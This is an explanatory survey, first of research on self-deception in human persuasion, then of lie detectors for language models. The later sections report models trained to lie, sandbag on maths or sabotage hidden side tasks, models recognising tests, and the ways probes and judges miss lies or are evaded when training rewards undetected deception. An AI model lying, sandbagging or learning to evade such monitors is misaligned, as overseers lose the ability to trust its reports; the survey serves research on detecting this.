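Much of the evidence might also reflect ordinary overconfidence, since people may overrate themselves because it feels good or calms their nerves, without any audience in mind. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated people who overrated themselves and underrated people who underrated themselves. That fits the theory that self-deception helps people deceive others, but an outgoing personality could produce both the high self-rating and the good impression. Separating these explanations requires an experiment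 that changes people's reason for persuading others and measures whether their own beliefs change with it.

The theory also depends on liars giving themselves away, but people are poor at detecting lies, which suggests that liars rarely do so in ways a listener can use. That is why the numbers in the first column of the table are so small. Defenders can reply that most studies use strangers with little at stake, and that spouses, recruiters and loan officers may be better at spotting lies. Saving mental effort and facing milder retaliation would also be useful even if liars never gave themselves away.

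Self-deception may not remove the signs of lying. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, participants who had received uncertain feedback about their performance still showed deception-like skin responses and behaviour when they made claims about their performance. The researchers suggest that the participants were either telling a "partial lie" or deceiving themselves. If they were deceiving themselves, believing the claims didn't remove all the signs, although a listener can't see a change in skin conductance.

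McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral costs of deceiving people and the question of why anyone would believe a self-deceiver. They prefer a theory of self-signalling, in which people speak and act partly to give themselves evidence about what they are like. This could explain why some self-deceivers repeat their claims like a ritual without seeming to believe them.

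The car lot example shows why credibility matters. Suppose buyers have a detector that catches 90% of conscious lies and raises no false alarms. All 300 dealers say "good", though only 100 cars are. If every dealer knows the truth, the detector misses 20 lies, and 83% of the unflagged cars are good. But if 44% of the dealers with bad cars sincerely believe their cars are good, the detector flags only 100 dealers, like the 50% detector in the first section. Only half the unflagged cars are then good, so buyers who need 50% confidence break even. If any more dealers deceived themselves, these buyers would stop buying. Self-deception therefore pays only while enough of the other dealers with bad cars know their cars are bad.

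### Paying people to seem clever

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether a reason to persuade others changes what people privately believe. In Munich, 288 participants took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face meetings that they had done well. Before any meeting, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and they were paid for accuracy.

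Those who expected to persuade employers put their chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others. The true average was 50%. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

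The comparison group was overconfident too, by 8 points in the main experiment and 4 in the follow-up. So ordinary overconfidence explains a good part of the result, but not the difference between the groups. The follow-up also tested for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or wanting to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence of them.

False confidence cost these participants almost nothing. Someone already 8 points too confident would lose about one cent, on average, by becoming 4 points more confident. The experiment shows that people shift their beliefs when *C* is close to zero, but not how they behave when mistakes are expensive.

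Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence persuades by using chance to raise or lower contestants' confidence. Each contestant saw a ball that was black with a probability of 75% if they were in the top two and 25% if they weren't, so some got good or bad news by luck. Contestants then told each employer in one sentence how likely they thought it was that they had been in the top two. Employers earned more for judging them accurately.

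Each extra point of private confidence raised employers' estimates by 0.32 points. Among contestants who stated the same number, the effect was still 0.29 points, so something about how they spoke or looked seems to have mattered. This is the best evidence that sincere belief is useful in itself. But at that rate, the 4 to 6 points of extra confidence that people gave themselves would raise an employer's estimate by only 1 to 2 points.

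In a third of the sessions, employers first read a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars, with tips such as watching for fidgeting and fast breathing. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected real confidence to matter more to these employers. The test failed because, by chance, very few contestants got misleading feedback. The estimate suggests that confidence didn't help at all with trained employers, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Contestants didn't know about the tutorial, so it couldn't have affected how much they deceived themselves.

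Earlier research that Jian and colleagues build on offers some indirect evidence on that question. People with a reason to deceive someone unconsciously kept information from themselves when that person had higher status, but not when the person was an equal. Higher-status people may be better at detecting lies, as the theory requires, but they are also more intimidating. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell some senders that the listener has a good detector of insincerity, tell others that the listener will check the facts, and compare the senders' private beliefs.

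Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found a similar pattern when people persuaded others in writing. Participants who expected to persuade overestimated their test scores more, and when they could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way that made good news more likely. The extra confidence made them more persuasive. The effect on belief was small, about 0.65 of a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 31. Readers can't see a writer's nervous behavior, so part of the advantage of confidence probably has nothing to do with hiding the signs of a lie.

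### Debaters who come to believe their side

In competitive debating, organisers assign sides at random and debaters get the topic 15 minutes before they speak, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. They asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates. The second question left out the debater's own debate, so it measured confidence in the arguments rather than in the speaker.

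The table shows how far apart the two sides were, in percentage points. The last two columns come from the online competitions, where the researchers randomly varied the prize for an accurate answer.

| | Before the debate | After the debate | €5 prize, before | €50 prize, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Confidence in own side | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

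Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't clearly bring the two sides together. Economic theories of motivated belief predict that people will distort their beliefs less when mistakes cost more, but making the prize ten times larger had no effect on beliefs about facts. It may have reduced confidence, though that could be due to chance. Debaters lost about €0.19 per answer with the small prize and €2 with the large one, compared with the debate judges, who answered the same questions without a side to defend.

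The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating experience, compared with 10 among the rest, but the gap in confidence was no smaller for the experienced debaters. The gap in factual beliefs persisted after the debate, and most of it remained on the second day of the competition. When debaters divided money between charities, their assigned side had no clear effect before the debate and only a small one afterwards.

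Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side received higher scores. That could mean sincere speakers are more convincing, or that people argue better for a position when they already know good arguments for it.

### Persuasion without a lie to hide

Debaters have no insincerity to hide, because everyone in the room knows that the organisers assigned the sides. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters still changed their beliefs, partly because they thought of more arguments for their own side. People who spend 15 minutes collecting reasons for one conclusion may then forget how one-sided those reasons are.

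In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (2024), Zhang and Rand designed an experiment to separate this explanation from Trivers's. They paid some participants to persuade people to support or oppose a social issue, and paid other participants only to summarise the arguments for one side. If persuaders deceive themselves to be more convincing, their beliefs should shift more than the summarisers'. Zhang and Rand's conclusion is the title of the published version, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

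In an older experiment by Babcock and colleagues, participants played the two sides in a mock lawsuit, and pairs disagreed more about a fair settlement if they knew their side before reading the case. This also suggests that the bias arises in how people take in evidence. Schwardmann and colleagues report that an exact replication found the effect again, at about half its original size. The effects they found among debaters averaged about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that journals may favour large effects, and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people can easily persuade themselves.

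One-sided reading is a less natural explanation of the intelligence-test experiment in Munich. Participants there had no arguments to collect before stating their beliefs, although they could have focused on the questions they found easy. If people come to believe their claims in order to hide insincerity, they should do so more when insincerity is easier to detect. If they believe their claims because they have looked at only one side, better detection should make no difference, but having them read the evidence before they learn which side to argue should reduce the bias.

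## How often lie detectors for language models catch lies

Most lie detectors for language models look for insincerity, like the buyer who studies the dealer's face. They don't check a claim against the facts, as a mechanic would. They look for signs that the model itself treats the claim as false, either in the numbers it computes while writing, in how likely it is to give certain answers, or in its written reasoning. (The worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations.)

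### Four ways to score a statement

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each activation at one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*.

The *h*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. A higher score means a lie is more likely.

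To find the weights, researchers need examples of both honesty and deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model processes the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers cut off the end of the statement, leaving for example "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true. They then choose the weights that best separate the two conditions. To score a new answer, they average over its tokens.

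Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also train a probe on a follow-up question. They tell a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and ask it which country a city is in. They then ask whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".

A third detector, which Pacchiardi and colleagues devised in 2023, needs only the probabilities of the model's possible answers. After the model makes a statement, researchers ask it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For each question, they record the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". A classifier turns these 50 numbers into a score.

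The last detector is a judge, a second language model that reads the conversation and the first model's written reasoning. In Cooney and colleagues' version, the judge doesn't see the instructions that may have told the first model to lie. It rates its confidence that the first model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

### From scores to *q* and *r*

To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, researchers score many ordinary honest answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. The detection rate *q* is the share of lies that score above the threshold. The real false-alarm rate *r* may differ from 1% if the detector is used on honest answers unlike those used to set the threshold.

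Many papers instead report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified claims has an AUROC of 0.979 but catches only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allows 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it allows 1%. If the car buyer had a detector with those rates, 53% of the unflagged cars would be good at the looser threshold, and the buyer would buy them. At the stricter threshold, only 38% would be good, and the buyer would not buy.

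Small mistakes in setting a detector's threshold can greatly change how many lies it catches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by setting the threshold as the released code did, which apparently differed from the published method. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of honest answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the honest answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the same probe's detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

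### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested all four detectors in two settings. In the first, they told 31 openly available models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to lie or be honest about trivia questions. They used 64 prompts that told the model to lie and 64 that told it to be honest, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it wasn't told to lie. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

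They then trained models to lie without being told to. One model treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages, and a third invented academic citations. They trained seven such behaviours into each of two versions of the model Qwen. One of the 14 resulting models didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

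To create each behaviour, the researchers described it in a prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the model on these transcripts with the prompt removed, so that it behaved the same way without being told to.

They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged:

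(*q* + 1 − *r*)/2.

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for a useless detector and doesn't depend on how common lies are. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives *q* − *r*, which determines how large a penalty must be to deter lying. Unaided people score 0.54. The table shows medians, except for the judge's figure for prompted lies, which is the range for the two Qwen models before training.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie | *q* − *r* for trained models |
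|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 4 points |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 30 points |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | none |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | 64 points |

When models were told to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But on the trained models, the linear probe and the classifier based on unrelated questions did no better than unaided people.

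To find out why, Cooney and colleagues gave the prompt about the user's gender to a Qwen model that hadn't been trained to tell this lie. The linear probe and the unrelated questions did badly here too, so they fail on this type of lie with or without the training. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

The linear probe's threshold was also part of the problem. The probe still tended to give the trained models' lies higher scores than their honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary answers, and it was wrong for the trained models' answers.

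The judge's advantage comes partly from how the researchers chose the lies. They kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, so the judge always had evidence to find. Without reasoning to read, the judge does little better than chance. On Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma models, which don't reason in writing before answering, its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 even for prompted lies.

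### Larger probes and sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results with more training data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, covering pressure to lie, deception games and false reports about earlier work, among other situations. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

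The researchers tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. Sabotage is an action, not a statement, so after each step the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compared the probe's scores when the inserted answer was "No" and when it was "Yes".

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the strongest outside monitor did. The researchers set the thresholds for that rate using honest steps from the same test, so the false-alarm rate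 could be different on new tasks.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used different questions and only the newer Qwen version. When they trained simple single-layer probes on their own data, the median ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. The larger probe therefore explains about half of the improvement if compared with the best layer, and all of it if compared with the worst.

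The two studies' results look closer once a threshold is set for flagging lies. With the model's reasoning removed and false alarms limited to 2%, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught a median of 40% of lies across eight models, these seven and one of their own. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, slightly above the follow-up probe's 0.65. The detection rate ranged from 5% for the model that made deliberate maths mistakes to 94% for the researchers' own model, which secretly promoted a cloud-computing company.

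Even the 40% depends on a threshold that would be hard to set in practice. The researchers set it using each model's honest denials of goals it didn't have, but an auditor who doesn't know a model's goals can't tell which of its denials are honest.

The larger probe also did no better overall than asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. A model that answers "Yes" after a lie may still give "No" a higher probability than it would after telling the truth.

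The probes did much better on false answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the largest probe caught at least 86% of deceptive answers with no more than 4% false alarms, using a threshold from the training data. But the test included only answers that another model had labeled clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

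### Why results differ between kinds of lies

Probes often fail on lies unlike those they were trained on. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects several kinds of lies from openly available models. According to Cooney and colleagues, detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on its examples of models instructed to lie about simple facts. The average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but 0.67 on other kinds of lies. It was just below 0.5 when Llama and Mistral models chose wrong answers to avoid helping someone build a weapon. More training examples usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became better at recognising the instruction to lie.

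In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. No one type was always the best to train on. When models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, AUROCs fell as low as 0.12, meaning that an honest answer scored higher than a lie 88% of the time. Reversing the scores would produce a good detector, but a user would have to know in advance to do so.

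A probe can also detect something that merely tends to accompany lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests to separate the two. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that gives "(13)" the higher lie score is detecting disobedience. Another test makes the false answer the more likely one, and a third has the model play a character who believes it. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one test, but a new linear probe trained to avoid such confusions passed all three.

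One response is to build a separate detector for each kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Across ten test sets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. When the researchers picked the best specialised probe for each test set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. They then wrote new test scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, and the probe designed for each kind ranked in the top three only half the time.

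Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained one probe on many kinds of lies. Performance on the sabotage tasks kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing three kinds of lies never gave the best results, but they used only 1,000 examples and simpler probes. Cooney and colleagues trained a single-layer probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and got no overall improvement. Varied training data may help only when there is enough of it and the probe is large enough to use it.

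Averages can hide differences in how well detectors catch different kinds of lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the main AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for two Llama models combine lies told on instruction with spontaneous lies, and the detectors perform very differently on the two kinds.

### When a false statement isn't a lie

To measure *q*, researchers need statements they know are lies, but a model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three less obvious reasons why a supposed lie may not be one.

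The model may be responding by reflex. If researchers train it to give wrong answers to users called Alice, it may have learned only to produce those answers, without representing them as false. It may also be playing a part, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying. When a popular honesty test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent who had to hide a security breach from the President, its reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention". Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. After being told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was hard to persuade otherwise, although it readily dropped more obviously fictional roles.

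Researchers disagree about whether role-play counts as lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying if it plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, provided the same model says otherwise as an ordinary assistant. They reason that the user sees the same false claim either way. Suppose half of the false statements in a test are role-play, and a detector flags 90% of the others but none of the role-play. Its detection rate is 45% if role-play counts as lying and 90% if it doesn't.

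Labeling mistakes can also make a detector appear to catch fewer lies than it does. When Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the labels in one part of *Liars' Bench*, it disagreed with 34% of those that marked a statement as a lie. If none of those statements was really a lie, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of the lies.

Some models can't report reliably on themselves even when they have nothing to hide. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it said it had them about 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. Many earlier studies had used this Llama model to build their test cases, so the model in some of those cases may not have held the beliefs it supposedly lied about.

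Cooney and colleagues therefore checked whether their own models' beliefs affected other tasks. For example, they asked the models that were secretly certain of the user's gender to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. On a set of such tasks, the models based on the older Qwen version assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, and those based on the newer version did so 78% of the time.

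A belief can still be present in one conversation and absent in another. On the model that made deliberate maths mistakes, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the behaviour. The model that promoted a cloud company did so only for business customers. The probe caught 94% of its lies when it denied this to them, but flagged 2% of the same denials to free users. The low figure may be correct, because the model had no such goal with free users.

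Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried to establish what a model believes without relying on its reasoning. They asked a multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer. They then gave the model a hint pointing to a different answer. On all but the smallest models, their largest probe flagged between 53% and 97% of the answers that followed the hint, with a false alarm rate of at most 7%. But some of these answers may not be lies, because a model might reasonably change its belief after seeing what looks like an answer key.

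None of these methods can identify a lie that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning or its other answers, so such lies can't be used as test cases. Measured detection rates may therefore overstate how often detectors catch the best-hidden lies. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This leaves a judge with less to read, and researchers lose one way to label the lies they use to test every other detector.

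## Applying the models to AI systems in use and in training

When a language model answers a question, the model is the sender and whoever acts on the answer is the receiver. The receiver may be a user, another program, or a developer deciding whether to release the model. The state is whatever the model has information about and the receiver doesn't, such as the contents of a file or whether a test passed. (The worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations.)

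In *AgentDecept*, for example, an AI agent does a task and reports on it to a user, and the execution log shows whether the report was true. An auditor sorts misleading reports into false claims that the log contradicts, evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen, and omissions. Only the false claims are lies in the sense used here.

The incentive to lie often comes from the company that deploys the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests eighteen models as customer-service agents who know that the company owes a customer something it would rather not give. Some model families deceived the customer much more often than others.

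The penalty for a detected lie is harder to identify when the liar is an AI model. A dealer who is fined has less money afterwards, but a model in use normally receives no reward for its answers, and a conversation doesn't change its weights, the numbers set by training. Its gain and penalty can only be what its instructions describe or what past training rewarded. During training, the gain and penalty are numbers used to make each answer more or less likely.

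### A free sender or a bound one

Once training ends, the weights fix how likely each answer is in each situation, much as a grading policy fixes how many bad cars the dealership chain calls "good". The model can't depart from its weights, and anyone with access can sample thousands of answers to estimate how often it lies, so it looks like a sender with commitment. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for this reading on the grounds that training on human ratings turns a model's answers into a policy for persuading people.

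Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, also treat a misaligned AI as a committed sender, but without a lie detector. Their receiver guesses a string of yes-or-no facts, and the AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. They prove that the AI's best policy can raise the number of correct guesses by at most half, and not at all if the facts are independent.

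In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) prefer the free sender, because a model speaks after reading the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Sampling its answers only partly solves this. Models often recognise when they are being tested (Needham and colleagues, cited in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*), so they may lie at a different rate in use.

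Ordinary training also pushes a model towards acting like the free sender, because it scores each answer separately. A lie that scores well becomes more likely, and the score leaves out the damage to the credibility of the model's other answers. A salesperson with no policy has the same incentive. The chain limits its lies because too many would stop buyers from believing any "good" label. Rewarding a model for how much users trusted it over several months would bring its incentives closer to the chain's.

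The eight models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested didn't behave much like either kind of sender. They played advisers with a bias like that of the doctor who wants the patient to rest a little too much. In the most informative equilibrium, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 says only which of two ranges the state is in. The models instead tended to state the exact number plus their bias, such as 0.62 when the state was 0.50. These statements were false, but a receiver who subtracted 0.12 learned the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some of them could state the correct ranges when given the number of ranges, so they had at least part of the ability but didn't use it unprompted.

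### A detector that only informs the reader

Running a lie detector on a trained AI system's answers doesn't change the system. In Min and Ederer's model, the sender cancels the benefit of a weak detector by lying more. A trained system's weights are fixed, so the reader gets the full benefit of the detector's information unless the system learns about the detector during the conversation and responds to it.

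Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing models, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as being at least 95% sure that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model believes it has a certain hidden goal. The model denies having the goal, and a lie detector doesn't flag the denial. If the detector flags 2% of honest denials, it has to catch 95% of dishonest ones for the auditor to be 95% confident that this denial is honest. If it catches 40%, the chance that the model is lying falls only from 50% to 38%. Asking again may not help much, because a detector that misses a dishonest denial once will probably miss a similar one.

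Using a lie detector to monitor a model can turn into training by accident. If a developer discards flagged conversations before training the next model, or keeps adjusting a model until the flags stop, the detector starts to influence what models say.

### Consequences that the model can foresee

A model may have information that a flag will lead to a human review or the loss of its access to tools. The honesty condition then applies, at least if the model responds to such incentives. The relevant probability is the chance that the particular statement it makes will be checked.

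*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. A checker can test a report by changing one part at a time, but can test only some parts. Suppose the checker tests only the parts that the model reports as important, and that changing one particular part changes the answer half the time. An honest report of 0.5 for that part loses about 0.08 on average when tested, because the checker runs only three trials and gets a rough estimate. A false report of 0 would lose 0.33 if tested, but the checker never tests it, so the model loses less by hiding the influence.

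If the chance of a test doesn't depend on the report, honesty is best. Zhang and colleagues show that a checker can also mix the two approaches by reserving some tests, even a small share, for parts chosen regardless of the report. Honesty is then better than reporting nothing. When they gave five commercial models explicit payoffs, the models almost always switched between hiding and honesty as the rule changed. The advisers in the previous experiment also knew their payoffs, but had to work out a strategy for themselves. Models may respond to a penalty mainly when they are told what each choice will earn.

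*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. In its experiment, groups of five AI agents promised contributions to a common pot, and a manager could punish agents after seeing what each had contributed. Most models broke promises more often when punishment was anonymous, but GPT-4o's rate rose only from zero to 2.4%. The experiment used older models and varied how visible punishment was, not the odds of getting caught.

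### A detector that decides what training rewards

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector's flags are used to train a model. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer describes the incident and the other denies it.

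Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer an undetected lie to the truth, while expensive reviewers recognise lies but see only the answers that the probe flags. The resulting rewards were 2 for an uncaught lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. Under the formula that turned these rewards into choices, reviewers preferred an uncaught lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. (The original paper gives 5% for caught lies, but its formula gives 12%, as does the later paper by the same group.)

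If the probe caught every lie with the same probability *q*, a lie would earn

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

on average. That is more than the 1 for telling the truth only if *q* is below one-third. This is the honesty condition again, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2.

The researchers then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, mostly the largest, and compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question (eight here), and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict the reviewers' choices. DPO trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers, without the model generating its own.

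Models trained with GRPO gave mostly deceptive answers when the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies, even though lying should have stopped being worthwhile at half that rate. With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
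| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time before any of this training.

### Why the missed lies take over

A probe gives the same answer the same score every time. A detection rate of 70% therefore means that the probe always misses the same 30% of the lies in a particular collection, not that each lie has a 30% chance of escaping. The missed lies always earn 2. Training that samples the model's own answers can make them more common, which lowers the detection rate even though the probe hasn't changed.

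GRPO also has a brake. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which here is a copy that has learned to imitate the preferred answers but hasn't yet gone through GRPO. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The mix of answers that maximises reward minus penalty gives each answer a weight of

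(its probability in the reference model) × *e*^(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model tells the truth 80% of the time. One probe always catches 70% of its lies and always misses the other 30%. A better probe always catches 95% and always misses the other 5%. With the rewards above, the best mix is as follows.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Lies, 70% probe | Share of them caught | Lies, 95% probe | Share of them caught |
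|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 70% | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 16% | 34% | 10% | 81% |
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 80% | almost none | 41% | almost none |

At β = 0.25, 80% of answers are lies when the probe is predictable, compared with 0.3% if each lie had an independent 70% chance of getting caught.

Lying first declines and then rises, because training removes the lies the probe catches before the missed ones have had time to spread. A developer who looked only at the first row or two would conclude that the probe was working. With the better probe, the rise still happens, but later.

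Cundy and Gleave's results follow this pattern, although their values of β aren't comparable with those in the table. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. With a probe that caught 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

Other work on training describes the same mechanism more generally. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each round of GRPO strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its reward advantage. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that training makes more likely, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. They rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic, but included a suggested answer in each question.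 When at least half of the suggestions were right during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong one.

A behaviour that never occurs can't spread in this way. In a game from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a key usually works and an agent only occasionally needs a hammer. When the hammer was rarely needed, training cut the model's small probability of choosing it by between a quarter and a half. When a probe catches nearly every lie, the lies it misses may disappear for the same reason.

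The reward model also has fewer examples of missed lies to learn from when the probe catches most of them. Cundy and Gleave gave one version of the reward model the true rewards during training, so that it could better distinguish caught lies from missed ones. The probe then had to catch more lies before GRPO produced an honest model. A missed lie still received twice the reward of the truth, so the honesty they observed at high detection rates depends partly on how slowly the system learns.

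DPO gives a model even less opportunity to find the missed lies, because it trains on only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question. A model that copied the reviewers' preferences would lie 23% of the time with an 82% probe, whereas the DPO model in the table lied 15% of the time.

### Recommendations, limits and later experiments

Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in this way only if they catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data. They also recommend methods that explore less, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. However, methods that explore less, such as DPO, usually produce less capable models.

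The experiments used one dataset and simulated reviewers, and the probe's training examples came from the same source as the rest of the data. The experiments did not measure how helpful an answer was apart from its honesty. The Llama models had already learned to be fairly honest. Developers of the most capable models may not be willing to use such a strong penalty.

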